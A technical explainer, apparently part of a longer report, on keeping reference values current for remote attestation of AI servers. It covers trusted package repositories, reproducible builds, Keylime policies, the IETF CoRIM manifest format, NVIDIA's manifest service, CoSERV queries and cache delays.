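Neither the distribution nor the package manager has to change, because the new repository looks like an ordinary mirror, a server that hosts a copy of the distribution's packages. The machine's owner only has to direct the package manager to the repository and add the repository's key to the machine and the Verifier. However, every machine has accounts for software it does not run, and an administrator who adds a user by hand would invalidate the signature on the shared files.

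Anyone who stole the repository's signing key could approve malicious files, so the repository generates and uses the key inside an enclave. The enclave relies on Intel's SGX, a processor feature that isolates a program's memory even from the computer's administrator.

An attacker could also supply old packages, which still have valid signatures. To prevent this, the repository compares the package indexes of several mirrors. To tolerate *f* dishonest mirrors, it needs 2*f* + 1 mirrors and accepts an index only when *f* + 1 of them agree. With five mirrors, for example, it can tolerate two dishonest ones and needs three matching answers. This check took about 2.2 seconds with nine mirrors on different continents.

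The repository supported 99.76% of the packages. The other 28 included a webmail program whose script generates a random key for each machine, and several command-line shells. Ozga and colleagues excluded the shells because they thought administrators should choose one when they first set up the machine. They also found two packages that created a user with an empty password and a working shell, and reported both to Alpine's developers.

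| | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Repository size, before and after adding signatures | 3,000 MB | 3,110 MB |
| Time to process all packages, outside and inside the enclave | 9.5 minutes | 13.6 minutes |
| Average time to install an update, from an ordinary mirror and from the trusted repository | 110 ms | 141 ms |

The repository grew by about 3.6%. The median package took 1.18 times as long to process in the enclave, but the largest packages did not fit in its 128 MB of protected memory and took up to 1.96 times as long. Processing all the packages took 1.43 times as long.

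These delays are small compared with a ten-day rollout. After the first pass, the repository has to process only changed packages. The median package took 11 milliseconds and the slowest took 30 seconds.

The design still depends on the distribution to build its packages honestly and protect its keys. It also assumes most mirrors are up to date. If most of them were slow to copy a security fix, the repository would keep offering the old version.

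The prototype handled only Alpine's package format, although Ozga and colleagues planned to add Debian's and Red Hat's. The signatures reach the Verifier through IMA's log, so they do not cover code that runs before Linux or on a separate chip, such as host firmware, the BMC, or the firmware of GPUs and network cards.

Some Linux GPU driver packages compile a kernel module on the server during installation, and the result can vary with the server's compiler, kernel version and signing key. The operator can avoid this variation by compiling the module once and distributing it to every server.

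### Rebuilding from source

An outside party can check a reference value by compiling the same source code and comparing the hashes. If they match, the published file corresponds to the source, and nobody has to trust the original builder. This would test one assumption behind the trusted software repository, which signs whatever the distribution has built.

The person rebuilding still has to trust the source code and the compiler. Two builders who use the same compromised compiler can produce the same malicious file. Using different machines and separately obtained tools reduces this risk.

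The usual problem is that two honest builds do not match. Compilers and packaging tools may insert the date, a directory name or a random identifier, or process files in a different order. Developers cannot tell from the mismatch whether a timestamp or a hidden back door caused it, so they have to remove the harmless differences before the comparison is useful.

The outside party cannot produce the vendor's signature because it does not have the vendor's private key. It can compare the files without their signatures, or copy the vendor's signature into its own build before hashing. The choice depends on whether the machine's measurement includes the signature.

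Rebuilding works well for the operator's kernel image when the Verifier does not trust the operator. The operator can give an auditor the source, configuration and build instructions, and the auditor can then rebuild the image and supply its hash. The auditor has to finish before the rollout begins, or the check will cause a delay.

### Recording the value from a clean machine

The simplest method is to install the update on one machine and save its measurements. Keylime's policy tool tries to read the IMA log of the machine it runs on unless the user specifies a log. NVIDIA's controller software for data centres does something similar when an administrator approves a server's report and turns it into a bundle.

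As with those bundles, the operator has to assume the recorded machine is clean. Keylime recommends creating the list in a secure environment, ideally one with no network connection.

The recording can also be incomplete, because IMA's log contains only files the machine has opened since it started. A backup program that runs once a month will probably be missing from a list recorded on the first day, and every server may then fail on the night the program runs. Hashing the whole file system avoids this, but it also approves programs that nobody intended to run.

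Hardware variants complicate this method as they do prediction. If the example fleet has three combinations of parts that affect the measurements, the operator has to update at least three servers and record their measurements. It can do them all at once.

Comparing the new recording with the previous one is a useful check. In the toy example, the old log contains 412, 77, 905 and the new one contains 412, 80, 905. This is the expected result if the vendor announced only a new bootloader. If the kernel's measurement had also changed, that would need to be explained before anybody approved the new values. The check can catch an infection that arrived with the update or after the last recording, but it will miss one that was present during both recordings.

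Recording is often the only practical method for host firmware whose maker publishes neither reference values nor a description of what the firmware measures. Recording's weakness also matters most for this firmware, which runs near the bottom of the stack.

### Keylime under operating-system updates

Keylime marks a machine as failed if even one updated library is missing from the list. Ruffin and colleagues examined this problem in a case study of Keylime, *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice* (2025). According to *PRA-TLS*, their experiments showed that unexpected operating-system updates can make uncompromised machines fail attestation, and also identified ways for attackers to escape detection. Generating policies dynamically mitigates these problems, but the Verifier must still monitor the machines continuously online.

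A dynamically generated list prevents false alarms only if it changes before the machines do. Suppose an operator copies the distribution's repository every night at 02:00 and finishes a new list at 02:30. The distribution publishes a new library at 02:10, and a server downloads it directly at 02:20. The library is on neither the old list nor the new one, so the server will fail verification until the operator finishes the next list, about 24 hours later.

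The operator can prevent this by letting servers install packages only from its own copy:

1. It copies the new packages to a repository that the servers cannot yet reach.
2. It hashes the files and adds the new values to the list, keeping the old ones.
3. It confirms that the Verifier has loaded the list.
4. It makes the packages available to the servers.

The disadvantage is that security fixes arrive later. With one copy a night, a fix that comes out just after 02:00 waits about a day. Copying every hour would reduce the wait to about an hour and a half, if generating the list still took 30 minutes. The operator could also start a copy by hand for an urgent fix.

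### How far the methods apply to accelerator firmware

The software methods transfer only partly to accelerators. An operator can hash a firmware file, but the result may not match anything the chip reports. The file might contain several components, for instance, or the chip might decompress or decrypt the contents before measuring them. To predict the measurement, the operator would need the vendor's description of which bytes go into which slot.

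Some measurements, such as those of a GPU's fixed hardware settings, do not come from a file. For each variant it sells, the vendor has to derive the expected values from the design or record them from test chips.

Independent rebuilding is possible only if the vendor shares the source code and the build tools. A vendor that does not want to publish them could give an auditor access under a confidentiality agreement. It could also use a build system like the one Galanou and colleagues describe, which would prove to outsiders which version of the source went into the firmware. The auditor would inspect that version separately. Their prototype runs on AMD processors and was not designed specifically for firmware, so a vendor would have to adapt it to its own tools.

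For an AI server, the best available source differs by component:

| Component | Source of the new value | Check before the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Host firmware | Vendor's values if it publishes them; otherwise a recording from an isolated server of each variant | Compare with the previous recording and the release notes |
| Bootloader | Hash calculated from the distribution's package | Update one server and compare its boot log |
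| GPU driver, VBIOS and network card | Vendor's manifest | Update one device of each variant and compare its report |
| Operator's kernel image | Operator's build system | Independent rebuild, if an outside Verifier needs the value |
| Programs and libraries | Hashes or signatures produced from a local package repository | Install the packages on a test server and look for changes made by scripts |

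An outside Verifier that does not trust the operator should not accept the operator's recordings without further evidence, because the operator chose the machine and controlled what ran on it. For accelerator firmware, the Verifier therefore depends largely on the vendor to publish the new values before the operator starts installing the release.

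## Recording reference values in the CoRIM format

A vendor that has calculated a new hash still has to tell Verifiers which component and release it belongs to. If an AI server's suppliers each used their own format, everyone who runs a Verifier would have to write and maintain software to read every format.

The Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) is the IETF's draft of a common format for reference values and Endorsements. Birkholz and colleagues published the newest version, draft 12, on 1 November 2026. The draft also describes a reference Verifier, a step-by-step procedure for comparing CoRIM files with Evidence, so that different Verifiers reach the same findings from the same files.

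### The manifest and its tags

CoRIM files use CBOR, a binary encoding for the same kinds of data as JSON. The outer layer is normally a digital signature, which must come from the manifest's creator. Others can add their signatures. An outside Verifier could require an auditor's signature as well as the chip maker's, but then it would have to wait for the auditor before using a new value. A provider can instead send an unsigned manifest over a secure channel, and the Verifier then identifies the sender from the channel.

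The manifest inside the signature contains:

- an identifier, which distinguishes it from the same issuer's other manifests
- one or more tags, which hold the actual information
- optionally, a validity period
- optionally, the name of a profile, which is a set of additional rules for a particular kind of device
- optionally, the addresses of related manifests, which the Verifier is free to ignore

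Any change to a CoRIM profile, however small, requires a new profile name, and a Verifier that does not recognise the name must reject the entire manifest. If a vendor revises its profile along with its firmware, Verifiers may need new software before they can use the new reference values.

There are three types of tag:

| Tag | What it describes | Example for an AI server |
|---|---|---|
| CoMID (Concise Module Identifier) | Hardware and firmware modules | The expected hash of a GPU's firmware |
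| CoSWID (Concise Software Identification) | Software | The files that make up a GPU driver |
| CoTL (Concise Tag List) | Which other tags the Verifier should use, and until when | "Use the tags for firmware A and B until 31 March" |

### Reference values

A CoMID tag consists of statements called triples. A reference value triple links a component to its expected measurements, for example "the firmware of an Example Chips X1 should have the SHA-256 hash a1f4…".

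The triple can identify the component by class (such as vendor and model), by individual device or by group. When the Verifier compares a triple with Evidence, it ignores anything in the Evidence that the triple does not include. A triple that gives only the vendor and model therefore matches every device of that model, whatever its serial number. If the example fleet's 100,000 accelerators are all the same model, they can share one triple for each firmware version.

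Everything in a reference value triple must be in the Evidence, with an acceptable value. If a vendor adds the condition "debug mode is off" to the triple for its new firmware, but the chips do not report whether debug mode is on, none of the updated chips will match, because the Verifier is not allowed to treat a missing value as "off".

Four of the fields are especially relevant to firmware updates:

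| Field | How the Verifier compares it | What a routine update requires |
|---|---|---|
| Digest (the hash) | Must be equal | A new triple |
| Version | Must be equal, as text | A new triple |
| Exact security version number | Must be equal | A new triple if the number has gone up |
| Minimum security version number | Evidence must be equal or higher | Nothing |

The version field cannot express "1.9 or later", because most version schemes do not define an order a Verifier can rely on. A provider that wants to set a minimum has to use the security version number. If a triple contains both a hash and a minimum security version number, the device has to satisfy both, so the provider still has to publish new hashes.

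A and B each need their own triple. The digest field can hold several hashes, but they must be hashes of the same firmware under different algorithms, such as SHA-256 and SHA-384. If the field contains two SHA-256 hashes, the comparison must fail, so adding B's hash next to A's would stop both old and new devices from matching.

Birkholz and colleagues also define a flag for components that can update without a restart. The Verifier cannot assume that measurements of these components stay the same between restarts. The flag does not show whether an update has happened.

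### Endorsements that depend on the firmware

Some Endorsements apply to a component whatever firmware it runs. Others are conditional, and an update can make them stop applying.

Birkholz and colleagues give an example of a device from a fictional manufacturer, Acme. Acme's manifest has two reference value triples for one component, with hashes that start with 9a27 and a3fe. A separate company has certified the device, and its conditional endorsement requires the 9a27 hash. A device that reports 9a27 gets Acme's confirmation and a certification number, but one that reports a3fe would get only the confirmation.

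A Relying Party that requires certified firmware could therefore reject an updated machine even if the manufacturer published the new hash on time. The certifier's delay adds to the manufacturer's, and it could easily be the longer of the two because certification can involve testing.

A conditional endorsement can also cover several components. It could state that a certain driver and VBIOS are a supported combination, and apply only if the Verifier finds both. This is one way to record the table of permitted combinations needed when components are matched separately. A reference value triple cannot record a combination because each triple describes a single component.

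Another form covers a series of firmware releases. The endorser lists conditions from most to least specific, and the Verifier stops at the first match. For example, the list could attach a known vulnerability to version 1.0 and the statement "no known vulnerability" to version 2.0. This lets a vendor warn about old firmware without deleting its reference value, so the Verifier can report "genuine but vulnerable" instead of finding an unrecognised measurement.

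### Corrections, links and expiry dates

Each tag has an identifier and, optionally, a version number, which applies to the tag and not the firmware. If a vendor leaves a hash out of its published tag for firmware B, it can publish a corrected tag with the same identifier and a higher version number. A tag for new firmware would normally get a new identifier, although a vendor could also add the new triple to an existing tag, as Acme did.

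A CoMID tag can link to another in one of two ways. "Supplements" means the tag adds information about the same module, and "replaces" means it corrects errors in the other tag, which the Verifier must then disregard. Using "replaces" when B takes over from A would make the Verifier drop A's values at once. In a ten-day rollout, every server that had not yet updated would fail verification.

The manifest, its signature and the tag list can each have a validity period, which must have an end date but may omit the start date. The signer promises to keep information about the manifest's status up to date during this period. The period does not have to match the useful life of the firmware, and a short one does not mean that the firmware will soon be unsafe.

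The Verifier must still discard an expired manifest, so if a vendor forgets to renew one, machines that have not changed will stop matching. In the example fleet, about 520 servers would fail each hour, and all 12,500 within a day. If the whole fleet suddenly fails with no rollout in progress, the expiry dates are a good first thing to check.

Tag lists are optional. If the Verifier's owner requires them, the Verifier ignores any tag that is not on a valid list. Otherwise, each tag becomes active as soon as the Verifier receives it.

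All the tags on a list become active together. If any tag is missing, the Verifier must reject the whole list. This suits a server maker whose firmware bundle updates several components, because the Verifier will not start using only some of the new values. But a missing tag for a network card could also block the values for the GPUs.

### How the reference Verifier uses a match

The Verifier keeps a record of each claim about a device and who made it. Birkholz and colleagues call this person or organisation the claim's authority. The procedure has four phases:

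1. The Verifier checks the signatures and expiry dates on the manifests, selects the active tags and validates the Evidence. It then accepts no further input until the appraisal is over.
2. It adds the device's own claims to the record, with the device as their authority.
3. It compares these claims with the reference values. When one matches, the Verifier adds a copy of the claim with the provider as its authority.
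4. It checks the conditions of the endorsements and adds those that apply, with the endorser as their authority.

After a match, the record shows that the device claims to run certain firmware and that the manufacturer recognises that firmware. The original claim stays in the record, so later steps can distinguish what the device reported from what the manufacturer expected.

When a reference value does not match the device's measurement, the Verifier adds nothing and moves on. In the Acme example, it first compares the device's 9a27 with the manufacturer's 9a27 and adds the manufacturer's authority. It then compares 9a27 with a3fe and adds nothing, because they differ. This is sensible because a device can run only one of the accepted versions at a time and will not match the others.

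The Verifier treats a device the same way if it matches none of the values. The device's own claim remains, without the manufacturer's support. The Verifier does not add a claim that the firmware is bad, and the procedure does not end in an error.

The Verifier's policy must therefore specify what the record has to contain. A policy that rejected devices only when the record contained a warning would accept any unknown firmware, because unknown firmware produces no warning. A safer policy would reject a device unless the manufacturer's authority supports the claim about its GPU firmware, and would apply a similar rule to every other component that matters.

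Even then, the final record does not show why the support is missing. The device might have malicious firmware, or the manifest might have expired, used an unknown profile or not arrived. To tell these cases apart, an operator should have the Verifier log every manifest and tag it discards in the first phase, with the reason.

Birkholz and colleagues leave this policy to unspecified steps after the fourth phase. IETF's *CoRIM*, their slides for a March 2026 meeting, lists the removal of three optional phases that had covered the Verifier's own claims, policy claims and the processing of results. Removing them simplifies the draft, but it also means that two Verifiers can follow the procedure exactly, produce the same record, and still disagree about whether to accept a machine with an unrecognised measurement.

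An appraisal accepts no new inputs after its first phase, so it cannot use a value that arrives later. In the example fleet, a server that just misses a new value normally waits until its next daily challenge, unless the operator requests one sooner.

### Replacing firmware A with firmware B

Suppose Example Chips publishes manifests for its X1 accelerator, and the Verifier requires tag lists. The vendor starts with firmware A, adds B before a rollout and later withdraws A. The manifests, in simplified notation, are:

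```
Manifest 1, issued 1 March
  CoMID  id: x1-firmware-A    tag version: 0
         component: Example Chips, X1, firmware
         digest: SHA-256 a1f4...
  CoTL   id: x1-list-1
         active tags: x1-firmware-A
         valid until: 31 March

Manifest 2, issued 10 March
  CoMID  id: x1-firmware-B    tag version: 0
         component: Example Chips, X1, firmware
         digest: SHA-256 b7c2...
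  CoTL   id: x1-list-2
         active tags: x1-firmware-A, x1-firmware-B
         valid until: 31 March

Manifest 3, issued 24 March
  CoTL   id: x1-list-3
         active tags: x1-firmware-B
         valid until: 30 April
```

A's tag never changes. The vendor adds a tag for B in the second manifest, and after that only the tag list changes. If the operator rolls out B from 12 to 21 March, both versions will match throughout the rollout:

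| Period | Evidence from A | Evidence from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 March | Vendor's authority added | Nothing added |
| 10–31 March | Vendor's authority added | Vendor's authority added |
| From 1 April | Nothing added | Vendor's authority added |

The vendor issued the list without A on 24 March, but A continues to match until the end of the month because the Verifier uses every list that is still valid, and the first two include A. Giving all three lists the same identifier and increasing their version numbers would not reliably fix this, because the procedure has no rule that a newer list cancels an older one.

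If A had a serious flaw, the vendor might want to withdraw it immediately. Verifiers must discard a manifest if an authorised source has revoked it, although the draft relies on other systems to announce revocations. Revoking manifest 1 would remove A's tag and the first list. The Verifier would then also have to reject the second list, because A's tag would be missing. The third list would still work, so B would continue to match.

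The order matters because if the revocation reached the Verifier before manifest 3, the Verifier would have no valid list that included B. Every server would then fail, including those that had already installed the fix. Revoking manifest 2 would be worse, because it contains B's tag, which the third list depends on. A vendor can reduce the risk by putting tags and lists in separate manifests, and by checking that Verifiers have the new list before revoking anything.

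Shorter validity periods would limit how long A can keep matching without a revocation. Suppose the vendor issues a new list every day, and each is valid for seven days. A would stop matching at most seven days after the vendor issued the last list that included it. If the publishing system broke down, the vendor would have about six days to repair it before the latest list expired. With two-day lists, A would stop matching within two days, but the vendor would have only about one day for repairs.

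The example would be shorter with minimum security version numbers. If A had number 7 and B had number 8, a single triple with a minimum of 7 would match both. Withdrawing A would require publishing a triple with a minimum of 8 and making the old triple inactive, since A would still match the old one.

Without tag lists, the vendor would publish B's tag and the Verifier would use it immediately. Withdrawing A would then require the expiry of A's manifest, a revocation, a "replaces" link or a change by the Verifier's owner. Lists are more work, but they let the vendor prepare tags in advance and activate them later.

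### Older manifest formats

Before CoRIM, the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), the industry body that specifies the TPM, defined a manifest model with two kinds of file. A signed base manifest identifies the release and lists the hashes of supporting files, which contain the measurements. For a PC, a supporting file can be a boot log from a clean machine.

The TCG's PC specification uses SWID tags for the base manifest. These are XML files that companies originally used to inventory installed software. Each tag has a version number, and links can mark a tag as a patch for another tag or as its successor. CoRIM describes software with CoSWID, a more compact version of the same format, and adds CoMID for hardware and firmware.

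CoRIM's main advantages for a changing fleet are that one file can describe several acceptable states of a device and that tag lists can activate values from several suppliers together. The older formats' advantage is that products already use them. NVIDIA's GPU manifests are SWID files, while those for its network cards use CoRIM, so a Verifier for a server with both kinds of device has to read both formats.

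An operator could convert the SWID files to CoRIM, but NVIDIA's signatures would not be valid for the converted files, so the operator would have to sign them itself. An outside Verifier that does not trust the operator would need the original files signed by NVIDIA.

### An unfinished standard

Birkholz and colleagues' draft first appeared publicly in September 2022. The working group issued its last call for comments on version 09 in October 2025, and the draft was still in last call when version 12 came out a year later. After that, it has to go through the IETF's steering group before it can become a standard.

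Companies are already working with CoRIM, although it is still a draft. Slides from an IETF meeting in July 2025 list work on it by Intel, AMD, Arm, Google, Oracle and the storage company Solidigm, and note that the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, has adopted it. NVIDIA's network-card manifests follow draft 06, from October 2024. Birkholz and colleagues report that Veraison, an open-source project with libraries for reading and using CoRIM files, also supports draft 06, and they describe its code as alpha-stage.

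NVIDIA's files and Veraison's code should therefore match each other better than either matches draft 12. But anyone writing a new Verifier has to decide which draft to follow. A Verifier that supports only the newest draft might not be able to read files that NVIDIA already publishes. Supporting both takes more code and tests, and the work may have to be repeated when the final standard appears.

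Some of the changes since draft 06 are small, and the later drafts are meant to keep old files usable. Draft 12, for example, retains an obsolete way of comparing selected bits of a value but warns that a later version may remove it. Other changes add features, such as the support listed in the March 2026 IETF slides for signing a hash of the manifest instead of the manifest itself. An older Verifier might not be able to read a file signed that way.

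Under draft 12, a Verifier that does not recognise a field in a reference value must treat the comparison as a mismatch. This is the safe choice, since the field might contain an important condition. But if a vendor adds a new field to the manifest for its next firmware release, an older Verifier will treat every updated machine's measurement as unrecognised, even though the Verifier has received the correct hash. Verifiers therefore need to support a new field before vendors publish manifests that use it.

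In *Early Review of draft-ietf-rats-corim-09*, Fioccola (2026) reviewed the CoRIM draft for the IETF's operations area and rated it "has issues". He mainly recommended adding a section on how people would deploy and manage CoRIM, including possible backward compatibility problems. *Guidelines for Considering Operations and Management in IETF Specifications* (Claise, Clarke and colleagues, 2026), which is still a draft, requires such a section. Fioccola also suggested explaining the comparison procedure earlier, describing the CoRIM draft's structure in the introduction, and perhaps moving the procedure to a separate document.

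Salz (2025) had reviewed the same version for the applications area a month earlier, in *Early Review of draft-ietf-rats-corim-09*. He found it ready apart from small corrections, but thought it needed careful copy-editing and could have been two documents, one for the data and one for its evaluation. He was sceptical that the standard was needed. Michael Richardson, who guides the draft through the IETF's process, disagreed, and in August 2025 called it necessary and well designed, but also complex. He wrote that another implementation would help because nearly all the implementers had also helped write the draft.

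Revisions to the CoRIM draft have dealt with many of the comments on readability. The comparison procedure has been rewritten, and the introduction to draft 12 now explains how the document is organised. The data format and the procedure are still in one document of more than 160 pages, although the working group had set a milestone of March 2026 for splitting it.

Draft 12 also has no section on operations, almost ten months after Fioccola asked for one. Until it does, vendors and Verifiers have to agree between themselves on how long old and new lists should overlap, how to announce a revocation, and how much notice to give before changing to a newer draft. A chip maker with many outside Verifiers would do best to publish one set of rules for all of them.

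## Delivering new values to verifiers

Even if a vendor publishes a correct manifest on time, Verifiers may be unable to recognise the new firmware because the manifest has not reached them. The Verifier can fetch a reference value when it needs one, someone can push the value to the Verifier before the rollout, or the updated machine can carry the signed value and present it with its Evidence.

### Fetching, pushing and carrying

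A Verifier that fetches on demand gets whatever values the provider has at that moment, unless a cache returns an older copy. The provider doesn't need to know who its Verifiers are, but it has to be reachable during the attestation. Intel (2026) describes this problem for Trust Authority, its cloud Verifier, which checks the processor but forwards GPU Evidence to NVIDIA's verification service. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, a combined request produces no result, and the challenge can expire during a long delay. Intel can use a local GPU verifier instead, but that still gets its manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA.

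Pushing puts the value in place before the first restart, so a later outage does no harm. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a checklist for confidential-computing deployments, takes this approach for virtual machine images, requiring the operator to register the image's hash with the reference value service before the first production key release. Someone has to remember to push the values for every release to every Verifier, and a vendor can't push to an outside Verifier it doesn't know about.

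Large or isolated sites can keep a local copy of the provider's files. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that caches manifests and certificate status on the customer's premises. A site with no internet connection gets new values only when staff bring in files. If they do this once a week, a new value could be missing for seven days, so it makes sense to bring in each manifest together with its firmware.

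Having each server carry its new reference values to the Verifier ties their delivery to the firmware update. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the company publishes manifests for its ConnectX network cards both with the firmware releases and on its manifest service. An operator could store the manifest on each server during the update and have the server send it with its Evidence. The Verifier would then receive the new values from the first updated server to send Evidence.

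A compromised server cannot forge the vendor's signature, but it could run old, vulnerable firmware and present the old manifest, which still has a valid signature. The Verifier therefore needs to get minimum versions and revocations from a source other than the server.

| Pattern | When a new value arrives | When a withdrawal arrives | Usual cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch on demand | At the next query that no cache answers | When the cached copy expires | Caches and outages |
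| Push in advance | Before the first restart | When the provider sends it | A forgotten or failed push |
| Carry with the machine | With the first updated machine's Evidence | Never, without another source | A manifest missing from the update package |

### NVIDIA's manifest service

NVIDIA has run a public manifest service since August 2023, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*. Verifiers fetch from it on demand. Each manifest has an identifier that includes the product and the version. A page on the IETF's wiki gives these examples from April 2025:

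| Component | Identifier |
|---|---|
| GPU driver | `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05` |
| VBIOS | `NV_GPU_VBIOS_1010_0200_882_96005E0001` |
| Network card | `NV_NIC_FIRMWARE_CX7_28.39.4082-LTS_MCX713104AC-ADA` |
| Switch | `NV_SWITCH_BIOS_5612_0002_890_96105E0001` |

The driver's identifier contains only the chip (GH100, the Hopper design) and the version. The network card's identifier also includes the part number, so two variants of one card have separate manifests even for the same firmware version.

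The service has two main calls. The first lists the available identifiers and needs no login. NVIDIA's *Get RIM IDs* explains how to filter the list by manifest format or by seven device types. The second call takes an identifier and returns the manifest, with a hash of the file, its format and the time of its last update.

During an attestation, NVIDIA's software uses the driver and VBIOS versions to fetch the right manifests automatically. A new driver can pass as soon as its manifest is on the service, without anyone telling the Verifier about the release beforehand. The software will also fetch the manifest for an old driver with a known flaw, so the Verifier has to enforce a minimum version and check that the manifest's certificate hasn't been revoked.

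If a version has no file, the lookup fails before the Verifier can compare any measurements. NVIDIA's *Attestation C SDK* has separate error codes for a missing manifest, a failed connection and a measurement that is missing from the manifest. The attestation result also has fields that show whether the Verifier could fetch the driver and VBIOS manifests. An operator should log these fields too.

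NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says a lookup may fail because confidential computing does not support that version. It tells users to check the list of supported versions and, if the failure continues, to stop using the version and report it to NVIDIA and the machine's owner. This advice suits a customer that has picked an unsupported driver, but on release day the manifest may just be late, so the Verifier should retry before anyone takes machines out of service.

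How soon a retry works depends partly on caching. According to the wiki page, the service's response contains no caching instructions, so each client applies its own rules. Caching one version's manifest for a long time does little harm, because its contents should rarely change. Long caching is riskier for the list of identifiers and for "not found" answers, which HTTP also allows caches to store. If a Verifier requested a manifest an hour before NVIDIA published it and cached the "not found" answer for a day, it would reject updated machines for 23 hours after the file became available.

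The service's interface changes too. In August 2025, NVIDIA changed how customers with a service key identify themselves, and older software did not support the new method. A Verifier that had not been updated could have lost access to new manifests even though NVIDIA had published them on time.

### Querying with CoSERV

NVIDIA's two calls work only for NVIDIA's products. *Concise Selector for Endorsements and Reference Values* (Howard, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes CoSERV, a common query format that a Verifier could use with any provider. The IETF working group has issued eight revisions since September 2025, most recently revision 07 on 6 July 2026.

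A Verifier can query by environment, which means describing the device. As in a CoRIM triple, it can give a class, an individual device or a group, and it says whether it wants reference values, endorsed values such as certifications, or the keys for checking signatures. For the fictional X1 accelerator from the CoRIM example, a simplified query and result during the rollout might be:

```
Query
  want:    reference values
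  class:   Example Chips, X1

Result
  X1 firmware, SHA-256 a1f4...   authority: Example Chips
  X1 firmware, SHA-256 b7c2...   authority: Example Chips
  expires: 12 March, 13:00
```

The Verifier did not have to know that the second firmware version existed. It asked about the X1 and received both hashes.

A query can cover several classes but only one type of information. A Verifier that requires certified firmware has to send one query for the hashes and another for the certifications. The two results may expire at different times, so after an update the Verifier could have the new hash but an old list of certifications.

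Alternatively, a Verifier can query by manifest identifier. The provider looks up the files and returns them whole, which should preserve the vendor's signatures. If the provider has several revisions of a tag, it must return only the one with the highest version number, so a Verifier that repeats the query after a correction gets the corrected tag.

If a vendor swaps the old firmware's hash for the new one in an existing tag, servers that have not yet updated will fail, just as they do when a "replaces" link is misused.

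Querying by identifier also doesn't reveal new releases, since a request for `x1-firmware-A` never returns `x1-firmware-B`. NVIDIA's service lists its manifests, but CoSERV's discovery document only describes the kinds of query a service supports. A Verifier that queries by identifier therefore has to learn new identifiers from another source.

Every result must have an expiry time, after which the Verifier may not use any part of it. A result cannot outlast the validity period of a signed manifest it draws on, but Howard and colleagues set no other maximum. Their sample results expire in December 2030. If a provider used such a date in practice, only the caches' own time limits would protect against old results.

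CoSERV is not in general use. Howard and colleagues describe Veraison's implementation as a proof of concept. Slides from an IETF progress update show experimental plug-ins for forwarding queries to NVIDIA's manifest service and AMD's key service.

Existing manifests can be awkward to adapt. In the ConnectX-7 manifest on the IETF's wiki, the class contains only the vendor's name, and the product name appears in the manifest and tag identifiers. An adapter would have to add the model to the class before a CoSERV service could find the manifest by searching for "NVIDIA, ConnectX-7".

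### Aggregators

A Verifier for an AI server could query the makers of the processor, GPU, network card and motherboard separately. It could also query an aggregator, such as the server's manufacturer, which collects values from all of them and returns one combined result.

The Verifier chooses how far to trust the aggregator. It can accept the combined result as it stands, which Howard and colleagues call shallow trust. Under deep trust, it also asks for the original files and checks them against the combined result. Each entry in the combined result lists the keys of the organisations that vouch for it, and the Verifier can compare those keys with its own list of trusted authorities.

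Shallow trust might suit an operator checking its own servers with values from a supplier it already relies on. An outside Verifier has more reason to get the original files, especially if the operator runs the aggregator. Howard and colleagues warn that a malicious aggregator might impersonate vendors, and that one aggregator can become a single point of failure. Repeated queries can also reveal a lot to the aggregator about the make-up of a customer's servers.

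Neither kind of trust guarantees that the values are current. The signature on an original file shows who issued it, but not whether the vendor has since issued a newer one. An aggregator could leave out a new manifest by mistake or on purpose, and everything it did return would still pass the signature checks.

Collection also adds delay. If an aggregator checks its suppliers every six hours and its results stay valid for one hour, a new value could take almost seven hours to reach the Verifier. An outside Verifier can detect long delays by occasionally querying the vendors directly and comparing the answers.

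### How long a cached result can stay out of date

Howard and colleagues expect Verifiers to use reference values far more often than the values change, so they designed CoSERV for caching. Queries contain no timestamps, and the same query always produces the same web address. A shared cache can therefore give many Verifiers the same stored answer. If responses might pass through untrusted caches, the provider must sign the result together with the query.

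In their example, the provider's result expires after one hour. The provider lets each client reuse it for 600 seconds and the shared cache for 3,600 seconds. Two Verifiers, A and B, ask for the same values:

| Time | Event | Left at the Verifier | Left at the shared cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A asks. The shared cache has no copy and gets one from the provider. | 10 min | 60 min |
| 0:02 | B asks. The shared cache answers from its copy. | 8 min | 58 min |
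| 0:11 | B's copy is a minute too old, so B asks whether it has changed. The shared cache answers that it has not. | 0 min | 49 min |

(The draft shows 51 minutes at the end of the last step, which does not fit its own timeline.)

Suppose the vendor publishes a new value at 0:01. At 0:11, the shared cache still returns "unchanged" to B, because it compares B's copy with its own and does not contact the provider. B can keep getting this response until the stored result expires at 1:00, and so go without the new value for 59 minutes.

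More generally, if the result lasts *R* seconds, the shared cache may keep it for *S* and the client for *C*, then

longest delay = the smaller of *R* and the larger of *S* and *C*

Here the larger of 3,600 and 600 seconds is 3,600, which is also when the result expires, so the longest delay is one hour. If vendors publish at random times and the shared cache is busy enough to refill as soon as its copy expires, the average delay is half an hour. Without the shared cache, the longest delay would be ten minutes and the average about five minutes.

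The formula assumes that clients know how old a copy was when they received it. Pardue (2026), in *Early Review of draft-ietf-rats-coserv-07*, found that the example gets this part of HTTP wrong, because its cache reduces the time limits instead of reporting the copy's age in a separate field. If a cache did neither, a Verifier could receive a copy just before 1:00 and start a new ten-minute count. The expiry time inside the result would still stop the Verifier from using it after 1:00, but without that expiry time the delay would reach 70 minutes.

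Pardue reviewed the draft for the IETF's HTTP specialists and rated it "Not ready", mainly because of caching. He also pointed out that a provider might send no caching instructions, which lets caches choose their own time limits. The mandatory expiry is then even more important, but only if it is set hours ahead rather than years.

### Bypassing the cache after a mismatch

In the example fleet, an hour's delay in delivering a new value can affect a server for longer than an hour. If the server fails its challenge at 0:30 because the verifier doesn't have the value yet, it normally waits until its next daily challenge, even though the value arrives at 1:00.

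Clients can avoid this by adding the instruction `Cache-Control: no-cache` to a query, which makes caches check with the provider before answering. After an unrecognised measurement, a Verifier could:

1. Repeat the query with this instruction.
2. If the new result contains the measurement, start a second appraisal, since the first one can't accept new values.
3. If it does not, report the mismatch, noting when the Verifier last checked with the provider.

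The Verifier can reuse the same Evidence in the second appraisal if the challenge is still recent enough. The affected server's wait falls from as much as an hour or a day to the few seconds needed for a query and an appraisal. The caches may store the new result, so the next server with the same firmware will pass without another bypass.

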